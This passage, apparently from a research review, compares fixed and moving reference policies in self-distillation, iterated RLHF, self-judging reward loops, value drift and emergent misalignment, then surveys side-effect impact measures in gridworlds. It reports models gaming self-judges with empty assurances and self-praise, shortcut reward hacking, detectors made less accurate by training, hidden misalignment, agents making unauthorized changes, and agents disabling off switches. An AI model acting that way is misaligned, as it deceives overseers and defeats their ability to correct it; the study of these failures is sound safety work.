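In the coding experiment, the large gap is between the current teacher and the other three, whose differences from each other are close to the noise between runs. The experiment was too short to show how an averaged teacher differs from a true anchor. The averaged teacher used μ = 0.01, so after 90 steps it still contained about 40% of the initial weights. After 500 steps it would contain less than 1%. The trust-region teacher gives the initial teacher's log-probabilities a 99% weight however long training lasts. If the extra information always shifts the log-probabilities by the same amount, a student of this teacher ends up only about 1% further from the start than a student of a frozen teacher.

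Guo and colleagues found that copying the student into the teacher every 50 steps looked best after 100 steps, when only one copy had been made early enough to affect training. In a 300-step run, accuracy with this method fell to zero after step 189. They attribute the collapse to a scheduled copy made while the student was temporarily drifting, after which the teacher kept reinforcing the fault. The averaged teacher peaked at 79.8% and ended at 71.3%. Their own method, which copies the student only if its reward has risen since the last copy and its response lengths are stable, made three copies and ended at 80.6%. These checks protect against visible failures, but a student that exploits a flawed reward would pass the reward check. The 300-step comparison did not include a frozen teacher.

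The current teacher, which moved with the student, worked for Yin and colleagues because it learned to check its work as the student did, while the frozen teacher increasingly discouraged checking. They found that the frozen teacher, even when given the solution, assigned a probability of 94.5% to ending the response after a wrong answer. It assigned only 22% to words such as "Wait" at points where the student had begun to reconsider. Much of the gain may be recovery of an existing skill, since the same 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.1% before training when allowed to think at length, close to the 65.8% after training. The smaller model's accuracy also began to fall after step 50 when training used the moving teacher alone.

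Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, also studied mathematics but found that a fixed initial teacher beat a slowly moving one. A teacher that sees the solution writes confidently, and the student copies this confidence without having the solution. If the teacher then learns from the student, each can make the other more confident. This is the same loop as in Yin and colleagues' experiments, but it amplifies a harmful habit instead of a useful one. The studies also differ in their losses, prompts and models, so they do not settle which teacher is best for mathematics.

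A teacher can be improved and still stay fixed while the student trains. In *Train Ahead, Distill Back*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model for a while, froze the result as a teacher and restarted the student from the original weights. When this later model supplied both the worked solutions and the predictions to imitate, an 8-billion-parameter student scored 64.4%, compared with 48.8% under ordinary self-distillation. Both references stayed fixed throughout the second run. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, concludes that frozen weights impose a ceiling on performance, while updating the teacher at the student's pace removes all anchoring. The restart raises that ceiling and keeps the target fixed.

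### Stratego and Diplomacy

Two earlier game-playing projects chose opposite references, for reasons that carry over to other systems. In a game, a penalty for diverging from a fixed reference changes the solution. Suppose an attacker chooses between site A, worth 2, and site B, worth 1, while a defender can guard only one of them. The attacker earns the site's value if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. At the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, the attacker chooses A a third of the time and earns 0.67 on average. If both players pay a penalty of β = 1 for diverging from an even split between the sites, the attacker chooses A 52% of the time. A defender who notices this can guard A every time and hold the attacker to an average of 0.48.

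DeepNash, which DeepMind built in 2022 to play the board game Stratego, removes this bias by moving its reference. It solves the game with the penalty, makes the solution the new reference and repeats. In the attack example, the attacker's share of attacks on A falls past one third and then rises again, in swings that shrink towards the equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that DeepNash's method puts the penalty into the reward so that the game stays zero-sum, and that magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet is always somewhat exploitable. Sokota and colleagues tried both a magnet that trails behind the policy and a fixed magnet whose pull weakens over time. On small games, both approached the equilibrium and were competitive with a standard equilibrium-finding algorithm. *EMAgnet* (2026) uses a running average of the weights as the reference in larger games.

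The researchers at Meta who built agents for Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and betrayals, used a fixed reference, a model of human play trained on records of real games. Their method, piKL, searches for strong moves while paying a KL penalty for diverging from what people would probably do. Sokota and colleagues describe its original purpose as predicting human moves more accurately, and it converges to an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. The penalty biases that equilibrium toward human play. This is intended, because agents that train only against copies of themselves can settle on signals and habits that work among the copies but mean nothing to a person. The human reference provides information about which conventions people use, which is missing from the reward in such games.

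In Stratego, winning is exactly what the designers want and the reference only stabilizes training, so discarding it loses nothing. When the reward is incomplete, a language model's starting policy is more like the reference in Diplomacy, because it contains information that the reward lacks. In the program-repair example, a shortcut and an honest repair both pass the tests and earn the same reward. The only evidence that they differ is in the starting policy, which avoids the shortcut 99% of the time, and each update to the reference erases some of that evidence.

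## Evidence on drift across rounds of training

Developers often run RLHF in rounds. After each one, they collect judgments on the model's latest responses, refit the reward model and train again. A new round can start from the original model or from the model the last round produced. In the second case, change can accumulate across rounds, as it can across the updates of a single run.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

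Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, followed this process for four rounds. Their policy was a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters, already fine-tuned on example answers. In each round, the policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better response in each pair, in place of human judges. They trained a proxy reward model with only 70 million parameters on these choices, then trained the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps, the large reward model also scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions, which gave the gold score. They ran every setting with eight random seeds except one, which had four.

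The researchers compared three ways to begin a round:

- Return to the original fine-tuned model, so that only the judgments carry over.
- Continue from the last policy.
- Interpolate, by taking a weighted average of the weights with which the previous round began and ended.

In the first round, the gold score rose and then fell, the usual pattern of over-optimization, and was negative past about 200 nats from the original model. When later rounds restarted from the original model, the gold score stayed positive even past that distance. The best results came from also training each new reward model on all the judgments collected so far. Gains shrank after the third round, and a small gap between proxy and gold scores remained after the fourth.

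When each round continued from the last policy, the policy over-optimized in the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Runs that combined judgments in the same way but restarted from the original model improved in every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference to a loss of variety, because after long optimization the policy's responses are nearly alike and give PPO little contrast to learn from. Interpolation improved from round to round on average, but it did not catch up with restarting and could not recover the seeds that had over-optimized most.

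Restarting discards the policy's progress each round, and the policy then has to regain it within 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues therefore call restarting robust but less flexible. Interpolation did much better with a reward model of 160 million parameters, and they suspect it could match restarting after more rounds.

In the interpolation runs, the KL penalty measured distance from the new starting point, so the reference moved whenever the start did, and their effects can't be separated. The start probably mattered more, because the penalty's weight, β, was only 0.0001. At a KL of 200 nats the penalty is 0.02, and under the formula that links these reward scores to preferences, a response that scores 0.02 higher wins just 50.5% of comparisons. A penalty that small couldn't have held the policy back much, whatever the reference. A cleaner test would continue from the last policy while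 penalizing distance from the original model, with a β large enough to matter. Ackermann and colleagues did separate the reference from the policy's position by resetting one and not the other, but they kept the same reward model throughout each run.

### What fresh judgments add

Tang and colleagues' bound on a reward model's error grows with the distance between the policy's responses and the reward model's training data. Collecting fresh judgments on the policy's current responses shortens that distance. Suppose that in the first round a policy learns to pad its answers with flattery, which the reward model overrates. The pairs collected for the second round then contain flattery, the judge marks it down, and the next reward model learns to do the same. The policy, data and reward model all change, but the judge's standard stays fixed and lies outside the models being trained.

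Wolf and colleagues compared training the reward model on only the latest judgments, on an equal sample from every round, and on all the judgments collected so far. Using all of them gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats, which they attribute to the larger dataset. Old judgments may also help because a policy that restarts from the original model can return to an old exploit, and a reward model trained only on recent responses may no longer detect it. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds did not work as well at 70 million parameters, though combining their scores came close at 160 million.

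Repeated rounds of training do not necessarily converge. Wolf and colleagues compare the process with performative prediction, the study of models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. In that setting, repeated retraining converges if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. That condition generally fails with PPO, which can turn a slight change in the reward model into a very different policy.

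The simulated judge was also correct by definition. Real judges share blind spots, so a false answer that persuades them all would win in every round, and fresh judgments would reinforce the error.

### Loops in which the model judges itself

Without an outside judge, the standard used to reward a policy can fail along with the policy. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model without showing it any correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and a solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer. This works at first because the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. With each of three training sets, accuracy on unseen competition problems peaked at roughly double its starting level.

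On the largest set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on the true answers kept improving it. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text and then gave almost the same final answer to every problem, which earns full reward because all 32 solutions agree.

These runs included a KL penalty against a fixed reference, the base model, but at β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used, the penalty was too weak to stop the collapse. The reference was more useful for detecting the collapse, because divergence from the base model jumped just as accuracy began to fall. Shafayat and colleagues also point out that developers can stop training in time if they keep a small set of problems with known answers.

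Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used a more direct form of self-judgment. After a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered a grade-school mathematics problem, the same model was asked "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as in training with true answers. In much longer runs, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, and the solutions came to contain many empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

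They also found little difference in accuracy between a judge that changed with the policy and a frozen copy of the original model. With frozen judges from two other model families, accuracy peaked and then declined. Freezing a judge keeps both its standard and its weaknesses constant, and the policy can learn to exploit those weaknesses. A panel of four judges, three of them frozen, made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

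Accuracy stayed stable when the judge saw the correct answer in 10% of its prompts, and declined only slightly at 1%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these cases anchor the judge's notion of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 adds only 0.1 to the reward, whereas a wrong answer that lowers it to 0.0001 scores −9.2. A model that is caught occasionally can therefore lose more reward than it gains from empty assurances. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a model learned to sway its judge by praising its own output. One remedy was to take part of the reward from a rule-based checker, which praise cannot influence.

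Self-judging sometimes works. *RLSR* (2025) reports results approaching those of formal verification on number puzzles and integration problems, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. But *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that self-training can make a model worse through optimization dynamics alone, even without a misaligned reward model.

Even an exact test can miss drift if its time limit is too short. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a guarantee for each update need not hold over several. For example, a program might be able to solve ten tasks eventually, but none within the test's time limit. Each update makes it solve one task in time and lose the ability to solve another at all. After five updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. Comparing the final version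 with the original instead of its predecessor would not reveal the loss, because the timed score has improved on both. A test with a longer limit would reveal it, so the paper recommends running one from time to time.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from 54 self-modification experiments on six models. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model and persisted through more than 100 modifications. No model adopted harmful goals, even when it was free to choose its own direction. However, these models revised their prompts, and their trained weights presumably stayed the same. Unchanged weights could keep pulling behaviour back towards where it started, but repeated training would change them.

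### Distance and forgotten skills

There is very little direct evidence on whether a fixed or a moving reference better preserves a model's values. Experiments with repeated training mostly measure reward or accuracy, and experiments on values mostly cover a single round of training with one reference. There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether distance from the starting model predicts what a model loses.

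In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught new tasks to a 3-billion-parameter language model, either by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty or by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. They then tested its older skills, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. At equal success on the new task, the model lost far less of its earlier ability with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning.

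The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀‖π), measured on prompts from the new task. Because the starting policy π₀ comes first, this divergence is large when the model stops giving answers it used to give, which makes it well suited to measuring forgetting. In an image-recognition problem small enough for full training runs, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse order, which RLHF penalties use, explained 93%, total variation distance explained 80%, and measures of change in the network's weights explained between 34% and 58%. For language models, KL(π₀‖π) explained 71%.

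Reinforcement learning can stay close to the starting policy without a penalty for moving away from it. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, when answers are either right or wrong, an idealized version converges to the nearest policy that is always right. If the network can represent it, this is the starting policy restricted to its right answers. Exact updates with a stepwise reference approach the same limit. The distance moved depends on how much of the starting policy's behaviour is rewarded. With the new policy first in the KL divergence, a model that was right 30% of the time moves by ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.2 nats, compared with 4.6 for the 1% shortcut.

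Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a weaker link between distance and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. The table gives some of their results. Forgetting is the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Training method | KL(π₀‖π) | Accuracy lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters, general knowledge | Imitating its own initial correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
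| | Imitating a larger model | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, arithmetic | Imitating its own initial correct answers | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| | Imitating a larger model | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 70.6 | −0.6 |

A KL divergence of 3.0 came with a loss of 14 points in one case, while a divergence of 70.6 came with a slight gain in another. This mismatch comes partly from pooling tasks on which KL has very different scales. Within each task, reinforcement learning moved the model least and did the least damage, but of the two imitation methods, the one that moved it farther did slightly less damage.

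Chen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty (β = 0.05) from reinforcement learning and saw little change in forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Which version of the model wrote the training data mattered more. Models forgot a great deal when they imitated answers written once by the initial model, but forgetting was mild or absent when the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Renewing part of a training process therefore need not increase drift. This does not contradict the case for a fixed KL reference, because training data pull a model towards themselves, whereas a penalty only resists movement.

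### Distance and expressed values

Training can change a model's values without changing its skills. For example, a model can keep all its knowledge of chemistry while the opinions it expresses about immigration change. Its KL divergence from an earlier version can also be small on chemistry prompts and large on immigration prompts.

If one prompt in 1,000 concerns a contested question, the earlier shift from 50% to 90% for side A can add as little as 0.0004 nats to the average KL divergence. If a model instead keeps all its opinions but begins every answer with "Certainly", a word that opened only 1% of the original model's answers, the average divergence is at least 4.6 nats, more than 10,000 times as large. A penalty on average KL would therefore penalize the new opening word far more than the new opinion.

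Measuring stances directly avoids this problem. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, fine-tuning on example answers had the largest effect on stances. Models trained on WildChat, which contains real chatbot conversations, moved towards neutral answers, while models trained on Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions, moved towards supportive ones. These shifts matched the training data, as 72% of the sampled WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca answers were supportive. The usual KL penalty in RLHF measures change from the fine-tuned model, so it does not penalize this earlier shift and discourages later movement away from the stances learned in fine-tuning.

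Later training on two popular preference datasets caused less drift, because the preferred and rejected responses differed mainly in style. Bhatia and colleagues call this drift minimal, though in one set of PPO runs the share of supportive responses on climate change rose by 20 percentage points.

They then built a stronger test from 9,453 prompts, each with one response for a position and one against it. When PPO training favoured support for immigration, the share of supportive responses did not change, and when it favoured opposition, that share fell by only 2 percentage points. They attribute this stability to the KL penalty against the fine-tuned model. Lowering β, the weight on that penalty, let stances move further, which is the clearest evidence in these studies that a fixed reference can keep expressed values stable.

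A fixed reference alone did not keep drift small, however. Under DPO, which also has one, training in favour of immigration raised the supportive share by 53 points. SimPO, a similar method with no reference policy, raised it by only 15, probably because its training signal fades once the preferred response leads by a set margin. None of these runs used a moving reference.

A developer can ask every version the same stance questions and compare the answers with the original model's, topic by topic. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for monitoring self-improving models, measures drift from the initial model because comparing successive versions would let noisy short-term changes hide a long-term trend.

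### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. A model trained to write insecure code might recommend self-harm in reply to an everyday question. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a KL penalty against the original model prevents this spread.

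They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 5,400 subtly harmful answers from one field at a time. GPT-4o-mini then judged the Qwen model's replies to general questions and to new questions from the training field. The table gives the percentage of misaligned replies, from a single run of each kind.

| Training field | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
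|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Law | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty removed about 90% of the misalignment on general questions, although it measured divergence only on the training data. Much of the harmful behaviour remained in the field that the training data covered. A model can therefore give bad medical advice more than a third of the time and still look nearly normal on other subjects, so a test on general questions would miss most of the problem.

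The penalty also blocked some harmless learning. One task swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions, but training with the penalty never got above 1%. On questions in Faroese, a language in which the model had little proficiency, accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty (44.6%) than without it (41.6%).

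The effect of a penalty depends as much on what it measures as on where its reference is. Another method in the study penalized distance from the original model's internal representations. Its reference was also fixed, but misalignment after the legal training was 26.8%, no lower than without the penalty. The method that Kaczér and colleagues recommend uses no reference policy. It mixes in 5% of ordinary, well-behaved examples, chosen because misaligned models assign them much lower probability than an aligned model does. This cut general misalignment by about 94% on average, and the model could still learn the swapped symbols. Kaczér and colleagues also cite later work in which misalignment spread again after a little training without the KL penalty, so a model trained with the penalty in one round may not stay safe in the next.

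*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost at once, mostly because the good and bad examples differed in response length. With lengths matched, models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. A study comparing references over many rounds would need the same control, or it might mistake a change in length for a change in values.

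### Weak selection and hidden drift

The evidence so far concerns training that pushes in some direction. Clymer and colleagues examine the hypothesis that drift can occur without such a push if there are many modifications and the test for misalignment is imperfect.

The argument for drift begins with an analogy to entropy. Aligned behaviour is a specific arrangement, and random changes tend to break it, much as a warm pot cools in a cold room. Developers can counter this by testing each version and correcting the faults they find, but versions with faults that a fixed test misses will survive. Selecting harder against the same test does not solve the problem because it still favours those versions, just as longer training against a fixed reward model eventually favours outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

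Suppose each modification has a 1% chance of causing misalignment that the test detects and a 0.1% chance of causing misalignment that it misses. Developers always repair the misalignment they detect, but the undetected misalignment accumulates. The chance that at least one modification has caused undetected misalignment is 9.5% after 100 modifications and 63% after 1,000. If developers instead built every new version from the original model, each version would carry only the 0.1% risk from its own modification. But they would lose whatever the system had learned in between, as Wolf and colleagues did when they restarted each round.

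Clymer and colleagues raise a strong objection to their own analogy. Misalignment that no test detects is also a specific arrangement, so random change should disturb it too. The argument therefore needs a reason why drift would favour hidden misalignment over alignment. One possible reason, known as a counting argument, is that many more goals are compatible with merely appearing aligned than with being aligned. They know of no experiment that has tested this.

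Drift could also be too slow to matter. In one simulation of 10,000 agents, some drift quickly and others slowly. Selection removes the fast drifters first, so the aligned share falls only logarithmically, dropping about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. Misalignment builds up much sooner when the population starts with fewer very slow drifters.

A second toy model describes gradient descent against a misalignment detector that reads the system's internal state. Each correction can lower the detected misalignment by making the system more aligned or by making the detector less accurate. Training does some of both, so the detector gradually comes to overstate how aligned the system is. The detector stops losing accuracy if damaging it also damages abilities the system needs, because training then preserves the representations that both depend on.

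Observations of real models give the hypothesis little support. Clymer and colleagues point to R1-Zero, whose written reasoning looked mostly benign even though its developers did not train it for honesty or harmlessness. A reader on the Alignment Forum adds that if training on task success produces a model with bad aims, the cause is optimization for the wrong goal, and calling it drift is misleading. The reader also suggests that damage to fine-tuning would mostly make a current model behave like its base model, which might be incoherent but would not have misaligned goals.

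One small study has tested the hypothesis directly. Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned two models and gave them dilemmas between obeying the law and protecting themselves. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model hardly changed. Misalignment in GPT-4o-mini rose and then fell, which steady drift would not explain.

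## Impact measures: three baselines and the incentives they create

Impact measures compare states of the world, whereas the penalties described so far compare one policy with another. They are meant to let an agent finish its task without needless disruption, so that a robot carrying a box across a room does not break a vase. Designers who penalized broken vases directly would have to think of everything else in the room too.

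Today's agents cause needless disruption. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models the same 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model made a change that the user had not authorized, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings instead of one. Among the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included such a change. The benchmark finds these changes by checking everything the model changed against a list of what the task permits. Such a list can be written for a small calendar, but it would be very hard to write one for a house or a factory. Impact measures try to work without one.

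Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

In this usual penalized objective, r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, d is the deviation of the resulting state sₜ₊₁ from a baseline state s′ₜ₊₁, and λ is the weight on the penalty. Walking through a vase saves the robot only a few steps, so a modest penalty is enough to prevent it. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but a large reward can outweigh the penalty for breaking them. A complete ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however large the reward.

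*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives another reason to worry about irreversible changes in particular. Designers who see a robot misbehave can correct its reward function, but the correction comes too late if the robot has already broken the equipment it needs.

### Three baseline states

| Baseline | Symbol at step t | State used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
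| Starting state | s₀ | The world as it was when the agent began |
| Inaction | sₜ⁽⁰⁾ | The world at step t had the agent done nothing since the start |
| Stepwise inaction | sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | The world at step t had the agent done nothing in place of its last action only |

The number in brackets is the step at which the imagined inaction begins. Suppose an agent opens a window, somebody else switches on a lamp, and then the agent picks up a cup. The world now differs from the starting state in three ways. It differs from the inaction baseline in two ways, the window and the cup, because the lamp would be on anyway. It differs from the stepwise inaction baseline only in the position of the cup.

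The starting state and inaction baselines differ only if something besides the agent, such as other people, machines or natural processes, changes the world.

Designers also have to define inaction. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent a "do nothing" action with the same effect as being off for one step. Armstrong and Levinstein had earlier imagined a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two can differ, because the mere presence of an agent can affect its surroundings.

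### Measuring the deviation

Both of the main measures depend on what the agent could still do from a given state. Let R(x; y) be the highest average value of γⁿ under any policy, where γ is the discount factor and n is the number of steps taken to get from state x to state y. R is smaller when y takes longer to reach if γ is slightly below 1, and is the highest probability of ever reaching y if γ = 1.

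An obvious measure of deviation is unreachability, 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), which is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. It equals 1, its maximum, for every change the agent cannot undo, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no extra penalty for breaking a hundred.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose relative reachability, the average loss of access to all N possible states:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/N) · Σ_s max( R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0 )

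Suppose a robot can stand in five places in a room with two vases, each whole or broken. That makes 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states, and the robot can reach all of them while both vases are whole. Breaking one vase puts 10 states out of reach, a deviation of 0.5 at γ = 1. Breaking both puts 15 out of reach, a deviation of 0.75.

Attainable utility generalizes this idea from states to goals. The designer picks M auxiliary reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the task, and V_i(s) is the most that function i could pay an agent starting from state s. The deviation is

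d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/M) · Σ_i | V_i(s′ₜ) − V_i(sₜ) |

If three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 10 and 4 from the baseline state, but 10, 0 and 6 from the actual state, the deviation is (0 + 10 + 2)/3 = 4. The gain of 2 counts as much as a loss of 2 would. A version that counts only decreases, as relative reachability does, would give 3.3.

Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), combines this measure with the stepwise inaction baseline and divides the penalty by the total value that the auxiliary goals would have if the agent did nothing. In their test worlds, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty is then λ, so reaching the goal gives a net reward of 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

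### Interference: saving the sushi

The starting state baseline works well when only the agent causes change. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a conveyor-belt restaurant to show how it fails otherwise. A dish of sushi moves along the belt towards a customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, and it can do so equally fast with or without touching the dish.

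Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. The starting state contained the sushi, so relative reachability with that state as the baseline penalizes the agent for the customer's meal. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt before it reaches the customer. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference.

A later paper by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gives a precise test that removes the task reward and considers only the remaining incentive. If any course of action then scores better than the default, such as doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

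In a world with two states, if the agent does nothing, the world moves permanently from the first state to the second. The agent can also keep the world in the first state, from which both are reachable. It earns reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, each of which requires one of the two states. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent with nothing else to do will keep the world in the first state unless tasks that require the second state are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that require the first.

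Inaction baselines remove this incentive in a world without randomness. An agent that does nothing is always in its baseline state, so it incurs no penalty and could not do better by acting. The 2020 paper proves the corresponding result for its own method, which rewards an agent for keeping future tasks possible, but only to the extent that they would have been possible had it done nothing since the start. In a rerun of the sushi world, agents interfered once per episode when the method left out this comparison with inaction, and never when it was included. When a neural network estimated the values, the averages were 0.64 and 0.05 interferences per episode.

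### Offsetting: rescuing a vase and then breaking it

An inaction baseline that runs from the start has a different fault. In another small environment from the 2018 paper, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps.

If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the baseline state soon contains a broken vase. An intact vase then counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. Suppose the reward for the rescue is 50 and the penalty is 1 per step. An agent that rescues the vase at step 3 and then stands still is penalized for 17 more steps and ends with 33. If it instead puts the vase back on the belt, and the vase breaks three steps after the rescue, it ends with 47. Krakovna and colleagues call undoing the rescue in this way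 offsetting.

Lindner and colleagues trace the problem to what designers leave out of the reward. The designer rewards the act that signals success, taking the vase off the belt, but not the consequence that motivated the task, an unbroken vase. The penalty does apply to that consequence, so once the agent has collected the reward, undoing its success lowers the penalty and loses it nothing.

One way to prevent offsetting is to reward the agent for every step on which the vase stays whole. Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks. A reward large enough to do this may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other harm in the rewarded states. Many tasks have no clear end point. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished its task has a reason to resist being shut down.

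Offsetting can also do more damage as time passes. Naiff and Goel (2023) observe in *Low-impact agency* that people may have made decisions that depend on a change the agent made long ago, so reversing it could hurt them badly. They still think some offsetting is desirable. For example, a robot that opens a door on its way to the shops should close it again.

### Charging each change once

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. The agent is penalized once, when it rescues the vase. At the next step, doing nothing would leave the vase whole, so the baseline now includes a whole vase and the agent receives no further penalty. In the example, an agent that stands still after the rescue ends with 49, and putting the vase back would lower that to 48. This assumes that the comparison extends far enough into the future to include the moment when the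 vase would have broken. The stepwise baseline also avoids interference because it includes whatever other people are doing at each step.

Penalizing a deviation only once does not remove the incentive to undo it if the baseline stays the same. Naiff and Goel describe a 2022 proposal that penalizes the agent for the change in its deviation since the previous step. Over a whole episode these penalties cancel, leaving only the deviation of the final state. With an inaction baseline and no discounting, the agent would lose 1 for rescuing the vase but regain it by breaking the vase, ending with 50 instead of 49. The incentive to break the vase is weaker, but removing it requires moving the baseline to the world with the rescued vase in it.

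The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave.

### Every combination on three boards

Krakovna and colleagues tested these arguments in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. They combined each baseline with each deviation measure and tried discounted (γ = 0.99) and undiscounted (γ = 1) versions, with both decrease-only and absolute penalties. They left out undiscounted attainable utility because it did not converge reliably. Each agent learned over 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds.

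A score hidden from the agents was 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the unwanted behaviour that each board tests for. For every combination, the researchers tried eight values of the weight λ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score, so a badly chosen weight is unlikely to explain a failure.

The third board contains a box that blocks the way to the goal. On the quickest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes it sideways and can still move it afterwards.

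| Board | Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Unreachability | Good | Good | Good |
| | Relative reachability | Interferes | Good | Good |
| | Attainable utility | Interferes | Good | Good |
| Vase | Unreachability | Good | Offsets if discounted | Good |
| | Relative reachability | Good | Offsets, except undiscounted and decrease-only | Good |
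| | Attainable utility | Good | Offsets, though decrease-only sometimes avoids it | Good |
| Box | Unreachability | Box in corner | Box in corner | Box in corner |
| | Relative reachability | Good | Good | Good |
| | Attainable utility | Good | Good | Good |

The box results depend only on the measure. Neither route lets the agent restore the original arrangement, because after pushing the box sideways and back, the agent is on the other side of it. Unreachability therefore gives both routes the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one.

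Unreachability passes the sushi test for a similarly poor reason, which shows that a weak measure can hide a baseline's flaw. The agent cannot return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and does not affect its choices.

The exceptions in the vase world are more informative. An undiscounted, decrease-only penalty penalizes the agent only for options it has lost permanently. Taking the vase off the belt loses none, since the agent can put it back, so the rescue incurs no penalty to offset. The inaction baseline then works with relative reachability on all three boards. But designers who also want to discourage reversible changes need the stepwise baseline.

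Krakovna and colleagues also tested agents in an environment where the episode ends early unless the agent disables an off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents trained with decrease-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, while those trained with absolute versions left it alone. Being off reduces what an agent can do, so staying on counts as a gain in ability, and decrease-only penalties don't apply to gains. Absolute penalties do, but they also discourage improvements that people would welcome.

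### Five boards and one change at a time

Turner and colleagues used five boards, each with one side effect to avoid:

- Options: pushing a crate into a corner.
- Damage: bumping into a person who paces back and forth.
- Correction: disabling an off switch, even though the agent cannot reach its goal otherwise.
- Offset: rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt.
- Interference: stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

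They drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random for each trial, so the functions contained no information about crates, people or vases. They then changed one design choice at a time. In the table, "Yes" means the agent achieved the best available outcome.

| Version | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
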